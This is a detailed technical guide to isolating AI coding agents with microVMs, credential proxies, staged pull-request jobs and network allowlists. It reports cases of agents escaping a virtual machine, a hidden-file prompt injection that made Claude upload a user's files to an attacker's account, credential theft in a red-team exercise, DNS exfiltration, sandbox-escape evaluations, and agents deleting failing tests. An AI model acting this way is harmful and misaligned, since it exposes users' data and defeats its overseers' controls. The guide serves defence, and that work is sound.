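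Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, and the local virtual machine remains for existing desktop installations. In a cloud session, the loop and the code run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Both are therefore inside one boundary again, though the agent can still request files from connected folders through the desktop app.

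### Start-up time, memory and compatibility

Firecracker can boot a microVM in about 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead. Docker warns that these figures don't apply to its own virtual machine monitor, which it promises will start fast, though it gives no number. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* reports a start-up time of about 150 milliseconds for E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker.

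These figures cover only part of the startup time and memory use. After the kernel boots, the agent still needs its tools, the project and the project's packages. In Tracekit Box, an automated test that included downloading an image and booting the microVM took 28.5 seconds. That delay is small for a job that lasts several minutes, but it adds up if a team starts a new machine for every command. The 5 MB is what Firecracker itself uses. The guest's kernel needs memory too, and a build that takes 4 GB on the host will take at least that much in the guest.

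Linux software usually works well in a microVM because the guest has a real Linux kernel. On a Mac, however, products such as SideKernel run Linux in the guest, so an agent there can't build or test an app that requires macOS. Pipelines often run on virtual machines already, and a microVM can start inside one only if the provider allows nested virtual machines. Somebody also has to keep the guest's operating system up to date, not just the host's.

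A virtual machine has no access to the developer's project by default, so the developer has to share a folder with it or copy files in and out. Sharing is easier but weakens isolation, because it gives the guest access to real files and adds host code that handles the guest's requests. Cowork shares a folder chosen by the user, whereas KVM-Agent shares none, and the user has to review and export the results.

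Graphics cards involve a similar choice, because giving a guest direct control of a physical card exposes the card, its firmware and part of the host's hardware management to hostile code. KVM-Agent doesn't support this, so any AI model running inside the guest has to use the CPU, which is much slower. Most developers won't notice, because their agent's model runs on the provider's servers. It matters more for projects that train or test machine-learning software.

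### What security software on the host can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch for suspicious processes and file changes. In the date-library job, it might detect an install script searching for password files. If the script runs in a virtual machine, the software on the host can observe only the monitor process. Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their tools couldn't observe activity inside its virtual machine. The cause was the boundary around Claude, which also blocked the security software.

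As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may help reconstruct an attack but can't stop one in progress. Cloud sessions don't solve the problem for a company that relies on endpoint software, because they run on machines without that software.

A team could install security software in the guest, but an attacker with administrator rights there could disable it or alter its records. Nagashima notes that KVM-Agent's logs have this weakness and can't serve as a reliable audit trail. Tracekit Box records events on the host instead. A separate signing program, which the guest can't reach, logs each outbound connection, each command the host starts and each file change it applies to the project. The log doesn't show what the agent's programs did inside the virtual machine, so an investigator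 could see that a package contacted an approved server but not what it had collected first.

The host can still watch the monitor process. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, Firecracker used the same 13 kinds of system call for light and heavy work. If the process tried to start a shell or open the developer's files, that would therefore be strong evidence of an escape. This monitoring protects the host, but it does not detect theft that stays within the guest's permitted access.

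### How much protection the boundary gives

Docker aimed to provide "the strongest agent isolation in the market", and says that an agent trying to escape "hits a wall". The general case for virtual machines is good. Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda, and commercial services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use it to run agents. Anthropic counts both hypervisors and gVisor among the tools that have proved dependable across its products. But most of this experience dates from when finding a new way out of a virtual machine took scarce human expertise, which attackers had reason to save for valuable targets.

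The security company Trail of Bits reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary full virtual machine three times, including on a fully updated host. The result applies most directly to designs like KVM-Agent, which also use KVM with QEMU. It doesn't show that the model could escape from Firecracker, which has far fewer devices and so carries less risk. But some risk remains, because Firecracker also depends on KVM and the host's kernel.

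A capable agent poses a greater risk of escape than an ordinary malicious package. The package's author has to prepare an escape in advance, usually without knowing which monitor or kernel version the victim uses. An agent can examine its surroundings and try one approach after another. A virtual machine is therefore still a strong defence against most hostile packages, but a team shouldn't rely on it alone to contain a model with advanced hacking skills.

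Fast patching is the obvious first response, but its speed depends partly on the product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of isolation software generally had fixes ready on the day they disclosed a flaw through the usual coordinated process, but products built on that software could be much slower to adopt them. In May 2026, Arrakis still used a version of Cloud Hypervisor adopted in February 2025. The default version of Firecracker in E2B's self-hosted edition hadn't changed for 399 days, and outsiders couldn't tell which version E2B's own cloud service used. A buyer should ask how quickly a product adopts security fixes, and should update the host's kernel just as quickly because KVM is part of it.

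Updates didn't stop GPT-5.6-Cyber, so defenders also need to give it less to attack. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion that even harmless-looking features, such as a display, add to what an agent can exploit. KVM-Agent includes a graphical desktop and a clipboard shared with the host, which Nagashima keeps because it makes signing in to services easier. An unattended agent that works through a command line needs neither. A team can also remove sound, USB devices and shared folders, and prevent the guest from starting its own virtual machines.

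The host should hold as little of value as possible. An escape on a developer's laptop exposes personal files, browser sessions and keys for other projects, while a spare computer used only for the agent exposes much less. Nagashima considers it a credible alternative to run the agent directly on its own physical machine, without a virtual one, because there is then no host to escape to. Recovery, however, has to start from outside the compromised system. Agents can also be kept off the laptop by renting isolated machines. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a service that runs Docker's microVM sandboxes on machines Docker manages. The provider then has to protect its hosts and isolate customers from one another.

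Additional layers can contain an attacker who gets through the first. A system-call filter and the jailer restrict a compromised monitor, and network rules outside the host can stop it from reaching other machines. Geiger (2026), in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, argues for combining Red Hat's sandboxed containers, which isolate each workload in a virtual machine, with OpenShell. The virtual machine contains kernel exploits, which OpenShell can't stop. It doesn't filter network traffic, but OpenShell can catch stolen data on its way out. In the date-library job, a malicious release could copy the project's source code to an outside server without leaving the virtual machine, so only the network control could stop it.

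## Files, credentials and results that cross the sandbox boundary

Malicious code can do harm from inside a sandbox because a useful agent needs some access to things outside it. In the date-library job, the agent needs the project's files, permission to call its model and read the repository, and a way to return the finished upgrade. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage anything in the folder that a Cowork user shares with the virtual machine. Reducing that damage requires sharing less, since Claude would have the same access to the folder under a stronger hypervisor.

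### Sharing the project folder

Developers usually give a sandbox access to files through a mount, which makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox. Cowork offers three kinds. A read-only mount suits reference material, such as a specification, that the agent has no reason to change. It doesn't keep the files confidential, since malicious code can copy whatever it can read. A read-write mount lets the agent create, change and delete files. The third kind allows reading and writing but not deletion, so the agent can't delete files the user needs while cleaning up. The agent could presumably still overwrite a file's contents, so the user needs a backup or version control. Company administrators can limit which folders their staff may share.

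The software that enforces a mount has to work out where each path leads, because a folder can contain symbolic links, which are entries that open whatever is at another location. Suppose the agent may use only the project folder, but that folder contains a link to the developer's private keys. If the software checks the path as written, the path appears to be inside the project, so the software approves it and the operating system follows the link to the keys. Anthropic's rule is to resolve links first and check the final location.

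Links can also redirect files on their way back to the host. *Tracekit Box* describes a program that guards against this when it copies an agent's changes into the developer's project. The program never writes through a linked folder, and just before writing, it checks that nothing in the project has changed since it approved the files.

Mistakes in file access can undermine even a virtual machine's isolation. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes flaws in Docker's microVM product that could expose host files or sockets outside the shared workspace. Docker fixed them in version 0.42.0, and there were no reports of attackers using them. The guest had its own kernel, but that offers little protection if code in the guest can reach the host's files.

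Copying the project into the sandbox avoids giving the guest live access to the originals. Tracekit Box builds a disk for each job from the files that Git tracks, plus any new files that Git isn't set to ignore. It leaves out the repository's history and common kinds of credential file, and won't start if a remaining file contains a secret that the developer has registered. The agent's edits go into a separate layer on top of the copy, so Tracekit Box can list what changed. But the agent can't consult earlier commits, and a test that reads its settings from an excluded file will fail until someone supplies the settings another way.

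GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, where the pipeline machine already has the compilers and other tools that a coding agent needs. Installing them again in the agent's container would have duplicated that setup and required access to more internet addresses, so GitHub lets the agent see the machine's files read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a mode that shares only some system folders read-only but makes the home and temporary folders writable, because many coding agents stop working without broad access. A pipeline machine's home folder should hold far less than a developer's, but the agent might be able to reach a credential that an earlier step saved there.

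### Files that programs obey

Some project files contain instructions for software. Claude Code's project settings, for example, can define hooks, which were behind the simplest of the three early flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. The other two had a similar structure, and Anthropic fixed all three by waiting until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or executing a project's configuration. It advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its settings or accepting a connection from the same computer as warily as a request from the internet.

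The fix gives users a real choice but doesn't help them make it. A developer who downloads a repository to review it has little way of knowing whether it is safe, and the approval rates for Claude Code's other prompts suggest that many people will simply accept. Opening unfamiliar projects in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable limits the damage if they accept an unsafe one.

Trusted programs outside the sandbox may also later act on files that the agent wrote inside it. Claude Code's command sandbox makes some of these files read-only. Tracekit Box lets the agent edit them in its own copy, but requires explicit consent before the changes reach the developer's project. The files it protects include pipeline definitions, files that alter Git's behaviour, and some editor and package-manager settings. The version that runs in GitHub Actions always blocks these changes, so an unattended agent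 can't rewrite the pipeline that will test its work. No list of protected files can be complete, because some jobs have to change files that can also define commands. The date-library job, for example, has to change package.json, which can define commands that developers and pipelines run, so somebody still has to read that change.

Some files carry an agent's knowledge from one session to the next. Claude Code loads a project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions, and Anthropic warns that an injection planted in such a file is loaded again every time the agent starts. Destroying the sandbox after each job doesn't remove an injection stored in the project.

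GitHub limits this problem for the memory that its workflows store between runs. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) gives each run a trust level based on whose content the agent may read. A run that may read strangers' comments can use memory stored by more trusted runs, but those runs can't use the memory it stores. An attacker who plants text in a public issue therefore can't use stored memory to influence a run that may read only approved contributors' content.

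### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A credential is safest outside the sandbox, where a malicious package can't copy it and a manipulated model can't send it anywhere. An ordinary job needs fewer credentials than a developer's computer holds. The date-library job can download public packages without a password, and its tests may be able to use a temporary database that starts inside the sandbox with a throwaway password. The job then needs only a key for calling the model, permission to read the repository and, at the end, permission to open a pull request.

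If the agent has to hold a credential, it should be one that can do little damage if stolen. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store, and gives the virtual machine a token that has narrower permissions and lasts only for that session. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's access. But malicious code can use a stolen token within seconds, so the narrow permissions probably matter more than the short lifetime.

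A proxy lets the agent use a credential without holding it. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the model key stays in a separate container called the API proxy. The agent sends its model requests there, and the proxy forwards them with the key. Another trusted container, the MCP gateway, starts the MCP servers and is the only one with access to their credentials. Malicious code in the agent's container therefore can't read these credentials and use them elsewhere after the job.

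Code inside the agent's container may still be able to use credentials during the job. GitHub cautions against treating the API proxy as a separate check on who is calling when the calls come from code already inside that container. An install script could presumably send model requests at the team's expense, so the API key still needs a spending limit.

Tracekit Box applies the same idea to other credentials, such as a GitHub token, by giving the agent a placeholder.

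1. On the host, the developer registers the token and binds it to an exact address, such as api.github.com, and to one header, a labelled field in a web request.
2. The virtual machine receives a random string in place of the token. The agent's tools use it as if it were real.
3. When a tool sends a request to api.github.com with the placeholder in the approved header, a proxy on the host swaps in the real token and forwards the request.
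4. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt.
5. The proxy removes the token from the reply in case the server repeats it.

To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic to the approved address. Tracekit Box creates a certificate authority for each job, valid only for the addresses bound to a secret, and the virtual machine trusts it. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt connections to other permitted sites, so a placeholder could reach one of them, but the recipient couldn't use it.

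In an automated test on a real microVM, a server at the approved address received the real secret, and the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in a different header. Fuzzing found nine faults in Tracekit Box, six of them in the proxy. The worst could have sent a real secret to the wrong site while the log recorded the right one. The developers fixed all nine. The faults fit Anthropic's experience that newly written software around a sandbox fails more readily than the established tools beneath it. Nobody has yet tested Tracekit Box against a capable agent that is trying to get out.

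The placeholder method works only for secrets that travel in web requests, so it doesn't cover an ordinary database password. The proxy controls where a credential goes, but not what the agent does with it there. If the GitHub token can delete branches, a manipulated agent can delete them through the proxy without seeing the token. A team therefore needs to restrict the token's permissions as well as hide its value.

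### When a credential is left within reach

When people misconfigure a sandbox, the outcome depends partly on the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that this Anthropic model is less prone to breaking out of its sandbox.

A model can reach outside a sandbox without misusing what it finds. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that measures escape and misuse separately. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something useful for the task outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so both rates are probably lower in ordinary work. Even so, a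 company running thousands of jobs could expect some misuse if many of its sandboxes had a similar weakness.

Simple measures at deployment reduced how often agents reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. One was to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, which takes almost no effort and is worth doing for any unattended agent. This has no effect on a malicious install script, but keeping credentials out of reach helps protect against both the script and an agent that reaches outside the sandbox.

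### Returning work through staged writes

An agent that opens its own pull request needs a write credential, which an attacker could misuse through prompt injection. GitHub Agentic Workflows avoids this by giving write permission to a separate job that starts after the agent has finished.

1. The agent starts with read-only access to GitHub. It upgrades the library in its own working copy and runs the tests.
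2. To propose a pull request, the agent calls a tool named for that action. The tool only checks the form of the request and records it in a file, so nothing changes on GitHub yet.
3. When the agent finishes, the workflow masks any known secret values in its output. It then uploads the request and the code changes as an artifact, a stored file that later jobs can download.
4. A detection job gives the artifact to an AI model with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. Teams can add conventional security scanners. This job has no write permission, and the workflow stops if it finds a threat.
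5. A final job checks the request against fixed rules, cleans its text and removes links to unapproved sites. Only then does it use its write credential to open the pull request.

The workflow's author decides which operations to allow and how many. If the limit is three pull requests and the agent proposes four, the final job rejects the whole batch. By default, that job can write only to the workflow's own repository. Write permissions are also divided by task, so a job that creates issues doesn't need permission to change code.

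The main strength of this design is that the write credential never enters the agent's environment. The final job uses it only after the agent has stopped running. An attacker who takes full control of the agent can therefore do nothing to the repository except submit proposals. The drawback is that the agent finishes before the pull request exists, so it can't respond in the same run if the pipeline later rejects its work.

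Limits on numbers and destinations apply no matter how persuasive the agent's text is. The searches for secrets and malicious code are less dependable. GitHub rates its pattern-based credential search as only moderately effective because unfamiliar formats can evade it. The masking step looks for exact values, so it could miss a secret in an altered form. The AI check normally uses the same underlying engine as the agent and may miss the same problems. An attacker could also put text in the code changes to mislead the model that inspects them.

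The trusted jobs must also treat the agent's files as hostile. GitHub's specification describes how planted files could cause trusted software to misidentify the repository a folder belongs to. The software therefore relies first on a list of folders fixed before the agent starts, and checks the destination against the permitted repositories before sending any code.

A pull request can leak information too, because an agent that has read a private repository could quote it in a public one. GitHub blocks this by default. Its compiler turns the author's instructions into a runnable workflow, and in strict mode it rejects any attempt to switch this protection off.

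### What review must still catch

Automated checks can't tell whether a well-formed change is the right one. GitHub lists "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" among the risks that remain after its checks. In the date-library job, the agent might submit one pull request to the correct repository, with no secrets or suspicious links, that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code. A manipulated agent might weaken a security check in a way that looks like routine tidying.

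A reviewer can first check whether the changed files fit the task. A date-library upgrade, for example, should affect the manifest, the lockfile and code that handles dates. Changes to the login system or the pipeline would need an explanation. Tests need particular attention, because a passing result means little if the agent has changed what the tests require.

The lockfile is harder to review because it identifies packages without showing their code. A reviewer can spot an unexpected package or an unfamiliar download address, but a malicious release of a trusted package looks like any other version change. Even careful review of a pull request is therefore weak protection when an attacker takes over a trusted package.

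The pipeline often runs the new code before anyone has reviewed the change, so a malicious release could steal publishing keys from the build machine even though the agent's sandbox contained none.

Tracekit Box's example workflow handles this by splitting the work into three jobs. In the first, the agent works inside the microVM and reaches its model through the proxy. The second runs the code the agent wrote but holds no secrets. The third holds the token that can write to the repository but runs none of the repository's code. A malicious release could still run in the first two jobs, but the write token would never be on the same machine for it to steal.

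## How outbound network access is restricted

An attacker needs an outbound connection to get a project's stolen source code off the machine. Harmful code often needs one too, to download further code after it starts. GitHub lists both among the threats that its agent firewall should stop. Blocking outbound connections can prevent a compromised agent from sending out data or downloading more harmful code, but it doesn't repair damage to local files.

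The block on outbound traffic shouldn't depend on the model. In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Either a file boundary or a network rule would have stopped the theft. The network rule also protects source code, which a file boundary can't hide because the agent needs it for its job. When staff later shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. If an unattended agent had acted on it, any limits already in place would have been the only safeguard.

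### From name lookup to encrypted request

In the date-library job, npm must download the new version from registry.npmjs.org. The connection goes through four stages, and a filter can inspect different information at each.

1. npm asks a DNS server, which translates names into numeric addresses, where to find registry.npmjs.org. A filter sees the domain name and can refuse to answer.
2. npm connects to the address it received. A filter sees the address and the port number, which usually indicates the type of traffic, and can block either.
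3. npm and the registry set up encryption with TLS, the protocol that protects HTTPS traffic. npm's opening message normally names the server in plain text, so a filter can allow or refuse the domain without decrypting anything.
4. npm sends the request, which includes the full URL, some headers and sometimes a body of data. Encryption hides all of this. A filter that decrypts it can base its decision on the exact path or the content.

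If npm uses a proxy, it first gives the proxy the domain name, and the proxy then looks up the address and makes the outside connection.

A DNS lookup can carry information out by itself, because the query may be forwarded to servers run by the domain's owner. *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover. GitHub's agent firewall limits this by allowing lookups only through trusted DNS servers. Tracekit Box allows no lookups from inside the virtual machine, and its host looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved the connection.

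IP addresses are a poor way to identify permitted sites, because large hosting services put many sites behind one address and move sites between addresses. IP addresses work better for blocking groups of destinations. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused to connect to an allowed hostname if it resolves only to local addresses, such as the one where a cloud machine looks up information about itself, which can include credentials. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the hostname resolved to. Tracekit Box looks up each hostname once, checks the address and connects to that same address, so changing where the hostname points after the check can't redirect the connection.

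The domain name in the TLS message is more useful, but the program making the connection supplies it, and a hostile program may supply a false one. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist. Tracekit Box requires the name in the TLS message to match the one the program gave the proxy, and refuses connections that encrypt the name. It still can't inspect the program's requests to the server unless it also decrypts the connection.

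### What inspection adds and what it costs

A proxy has to sit between the agent and the site to read an encrypted request. GitHub's *SSL Bump* explains how GitHub's agent firewall does this. The firewall creates a certificate authority, which issues the certificates that programs use to recognise genuine sites, and makes the agent's container trust it. When the agent connects to github.com, the proxy presents its own certificate, decrypts the request and checks the URL. If the rules allow the request, the proxy forwards it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

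A team can then allow one organisation's repositories on github.com and refuse all others. The firewall also logs full URLs instead of just domains, which helps with incident investigations. Other proxies examine what a request would do. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic routes Git traffic through a proxy that checks whether the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before it adds the real access token. A domain rule couldn't enforce this restriction because every branch is at the same domain.

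The first drawback is a loss of privacy, because the proxy can read everything that passes through it, including any credentials in the headers. Cisco, which makes firewalls for company networks, lists privacy regulations and company policies, such as a ban on decrypting privileged communications, among the reasons to leave traffic encrypted. These reasons probably matter less on a machine that only an agent uses, since nobody reads personal email there. But the agent's traffic can include private source code and its whole conversation with the model.

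Inspection also breaks programs that use certificate pinning, because they accept only a particular certificate and reject the proxy's substitute. GitHub's workaround is to use only domain rules for such programs. GitHub's inspection doesn't support HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol.

Inspection introduces a new risk, because anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any HTTPS site to programs in the agent's container until the certificate expires. GitHub creates a new key for each session, makes the certificate valid for at most a day and deletes the key afterwards, although an abrupt shutdown can leave it behind. Despite these precautions, GitHub considers inspection inappropriate for running untrusted code or AI agents, even though the firewall was built for agents. Inspection is off by default, and GitHub's *Network Permissions*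 explains how to turn it on for agent workflows.

A sensible compromise is to use domain rules for most traffic and decrypt connections only to the few sites where the path or content matters. Tracekit Box works roughly this way. Its certificate authority covers only the sites that need a credential, so a stolen key would be of little use for impersonating other sites.

### Four requests from one build

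Suppose the date-library job makes four requests, and a team compares domain rules with URL rules. The domain rules allow the registry, the code host and the model provider. The URL rules also allow the whole registry, but only the team's own area of the code host and the model provider's address for model requests. Both sets block everything else.

| Request | Under the domain rules | Under the URL rules |
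|---|---|---|
| npm downloads the date library from registry.npmjs.org | Allowed, along with every other package on the registry | Same result |
| Git fetches the project from github.com/example-team | Allowed, along with every other repository on github.com | Allowed, but requests for other teams' repositories fail |
| The agent calls its model at api.anthropic.com | Allowed, along with every other function at that address | Allowed, but requests to upload files fail |
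| An install script contacts a domain that nobody listed | Refused | Refused |

The domain rules are enough to stop the install script from contacting an unknown server, and they don't require decrypting traffic. URL rules are worth considering for the code host and the model provider, which offer many functions that the job doesn't need. Data can still leak through a permitted destination under either set of rules. For example, neither set checks whose account at the model provider receives a request.

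The team could list each package's path on the registry, but an upgrade can bring in new indirect dependencies, and the build would fail until somebody added their paths. The list also wouldn't stop a malicious release of the date library, which would have the same path as the legitimate versions, so the team needs the cooldown to keep that release out.

URL rules are more practical for a company's own package server. In GitHub's example for Copilot, a rule for one project's folder on such a server covers everything in that folder but not a neighbouring project's folder.

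### Making the proxy the only way out

All three rules in the example depend on refusing any connection that isn't explicitly allowed. An allowlist only has to include the sites the job needs, whereas a blocklist would have to include the attacker's server in advance, and an attacker can set up a new one at any time. GitHub's agent firewall checks a blocklist first, then an allowlist, and refuses everything else. A team can therefore allow a company's whole domain but block one sensitive internal site.

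A proxy can enforce these rules only on traffic that reaches it. Programs usually get the proxy's address from environment variables, which are settings that each process receives when it starts. A malicious install script can ignore those settings and try to connect directly, so the sandbox has to block every other route out.

Claude Code and Tracekit Box do this by giving the sandbox no ordinary network connection, so the script's direct attempt fails. Legitimate programs that don't support proxies also fail to connect. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host, and the usual fix is again to exclude the command from the sandbox.

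GitHub's agent firewall instead redirects traffic. Rules in the agent's container send ordinary web connections to the proxy, even if a program is configured to bypass it, so programs need no changes. GitHub considered giving the agent a network with no outside connection, but MCP servers often start further processes, and each would have needed its own setup. The firewall redirects only web traffic and drops other protocols, so an agent that needs SSH, a common way to log in to other machines, needs extra rules.

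KVM-Agent's firewall runs inside the guest, so a compromised agent could remove it. An agent can't delete rules on the host without first escaping its sandbox. GitHub therefore has a second set of rules on the host, which lets the agent's network reach only the proxy and the trusted DNS servers. These rules also apply to containers that the agent starts on that network.

The two sets of rules make most failures safe. If the rules in the agent's container never load, the host's rules still drop the container's direct connections. If the proxy crashes, connections time out instead of going around it. The container loses the privilege needed to change its own network rules before the agent starts. According to GitHub, the network limits hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent's container, unless the firewall, another trusted component or the underlying system also has a flaw.

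An attacker who gains administrator rights on the pipeline machine can still open the network by removing the host's rules. GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the machine's secrets, and each job starts on a fresh machine. But a firewall on a separate machine could still stop the attacker from sending those secrets out. This second firewall is worth having for a model with strong hacking skills, since GPT-5.6-Cyber has already escaped from a fully updated virtual machine.

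### Claude Code builds its list from approvals

Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. When a sandboxed command needs a new domain, the developer can allow it for the rest of the session or permanently, so nobody has to guess in advance what a project will need. However, the list then depends on the same approval prompts that people stop reading carefully, and a tired developer could permanently allow a domain that only a malicious script needs.

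Permanent approvals also grant more access than the prompt indicates. Claude Code saves them as rules for its web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox. Existing rules for that tool also let sandboxed commands access the same domains, so a developer who permanently allows Claude to read a documentation site also allows sandboxed install scripts to send data there.

In auto mode, the agent lists the domains each command needs, and the reviewing model evaluates the command and the list together. Approval lasts only while that command runs. For the date-library upgrade, the install command could reach the registry, but the tests that follow couldn't unless the agent requested access again. This is narrower than approving domains for a whole session, although a malicious install script could still use any domain approved for the install command.

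In the mode that skips permission checks, connections to domains outside the allowlist are allowed by default, so even with the sandbox on, commands can reach any public site the developer hasn't blocked by name. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted domains in every mode. Company administrators can also limit access to the domains in their own central settings. Any team that runs Claude Code unattended should use one of these settings or put the whole program behind an outside firewall.

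Anthropic's example container uses the second approach. Claude Code's cloud sessions use a proxy with a default allowlist. Anthropic cautions that even with these controls, any environment with outbound access can leak data the agent can read. Isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model provider, which includes the user's prompts and the files Claude reads.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows sets its list in advance

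A GitHub Agentic Workflow may run unattended, so its author sets the allowed domains beforehand. The agent's container and the firewall share a private network, and the firewall is the container's only route to the internet. If the author doesn't specify any domains, the agent can reach only basic infrastructure, such as certificate services and common sources of system packages.

The author can add named bundles for particular programming languages instead of looking up every address that a package manager uses. The date-library job would need the `node` bundle, which covers npm, but not the Python bundle. Listing a domain also allows its subdomains, which can admit more than the author intended. The author can block particular subdomains or turn off network access altogether.

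GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes logs of every allowed and refused request. These can help an author remove domains the job never uses from its allowlist and investigate suspicious behaviour. If the date-library job suddenly contacts a site that earlier runs never needed, the new release should be investigated. However, the firewall protects one job on one machine and doesn't impose a policy across an organisation, so each workflow's allowlist needs its own review.

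### The Copilot firewall and its gaps

GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, works on assigned tasks in GitHub Actions. Its firewall is on by default and has a broad recommended allowlist. The list covers package registries for twelve programming languages, common sources of operating-system packages and container images, certificate authorities, and sites for downloading test browsers. Most dependency upgrades should work without setup, but an agent on a JavaScript project can also reach many services it will never need.

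In July 2025, GitHub introduced settings that let repository administrators add sites, drop the recommended list or switch the firewall off (GitHub, 2025). In April 2026, it extended this control to organisations, which can now set one policy and stop individual repositories from adding their own entries (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, repository administrators still choose the settings.

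Copilot combines the organisation's entries with the repository's. Every entry grants access, so a narrow URL rule presumably has no effect if another entry allows the whole domain. A team that wants to restrict access to one folder on a package server should therefore check both lists and the recommended list for broader entries.

When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that made the request. In the date-library job, a blocked request from the install command could be the first sign of a malicious release. It could also come from a legitimate package that downloads a component during installation, so the reviewer should find out what the connection was for before adding the address to the allowlist.

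The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that a team can configure to prepare the machine. A team may well install the project's packages in those steps, and if one of them is a malicious release, its install script runs outside the firewall. The firewall would cover the same script if the agent ran the install command itself.

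GitHub also warns that the firewall works only inside the GitHub Actions environment, that sophisticated attacks may bypass it, and that it is not a comprehensive security solution. For a team handling sensitive code, GitHub Agentic Workflows has the stronger network design of the two because it puts the agent's whole container behind the proxy, rather than only commands started in a particular way.

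### Why KVM-Agent leaves the internet on

KVM-Agent's virtual machines have internet access by default. Nagashima wants agents to obtain software, packages and data without waiting for someone to approve each source. The intended users include small research groups, which may not have anyone to maintain an allowlist for every project. A useful allowlist also depends on the local network and the services each project needs, so no single default would suit every project.

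Nagashima acknowledges that open internet access permits theft, and recommends the design for research where keeping source code confidential isn't a primary requirement. To limit what an attacker could take, each project has a separate virtual machine. Any credentials inside it should have narrow permissions and short lifetimes, while passwords and administrative accounts stay outside.

This is a reasonable choice for code that a research group plans to publish anyway. It is a much weaker choice for a company's private code, and even in a public project an attacker could steal a working token or use the virtual machine to attack other systems on the internet. KVM-Agent users can add stricter controls by filtering traffic on the host, or by disconnecting the virtual machine from the network when a task allows it. A disconnected machine can't reach a model hosted elsewhere, so most users who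 want tighter limits will need an allowlist on the host that includes the model provider.

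## When a permitted network route becomes an exit

Even an allowlist with only the model provider on it can let files out. Claude Cowork's network rules had to permit api.anthropic.com because the product calls its model there. Anthropic describes a case, reported by an outside party, in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The network proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

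The attack didn't break out of the virtual machine, and the user's credentials stayed on the host. The attacker didn't need them because the hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's own account.

Anthropic now describes each entry in its allowlist as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function available there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The domain that Cowork sends its prompts to, for example, also lets any customer with an API key store files. Anyone writing an allowlist therefore needs to consider what a hostile program could do at each domain, as well as whether a reputable company runs it.

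Anthropic also concludes that defences in the model couldn't have helped because they had nothing unusual to detect, but that seems too strong. The harmful request came from the user in the February exercise, but here it came from a file, and developers train models to resist instructions in files. A more resistant model might have refused, though none refuses every time. A log of domains would have been little use afterwards, because Cowork contacts that address in every normal session.

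### Tying requests to the session

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. It decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so Claude can still upload files, but not to a stranger's account. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which could have become an indirect way out.

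Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers. There, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer, and an upload with the attacker's key looks like the attacker using the service normally. The request's origin is visible only from the virtual machine.

Because the proxy runs inside the guest, code with administrator rights there could presumably interfere with it, just as it could remove a firewall. A team building something similar could put the check on the host, where *Tracekit Box* already swaps placeholders for real credentials.

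### Uploads at code hosts and registries

Most services that a build depends on accept data as well as supply it. In the date-library job, the agent needs only a small part of what each offers.

| Destination | What the job needs | What else the service may allow | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Fetch one repository | Push code, create repositories, post comments | That repository only, without write access |
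| Registry | Download packages | Publish packages | Downloads only |
| Model provider | Send prompts and receive replies | Store files in any customer's account | Model requests only, with the job's own key |
| Internal package server | Download packages | Store files, change settings | Downloads only, with a separate credential for each job |

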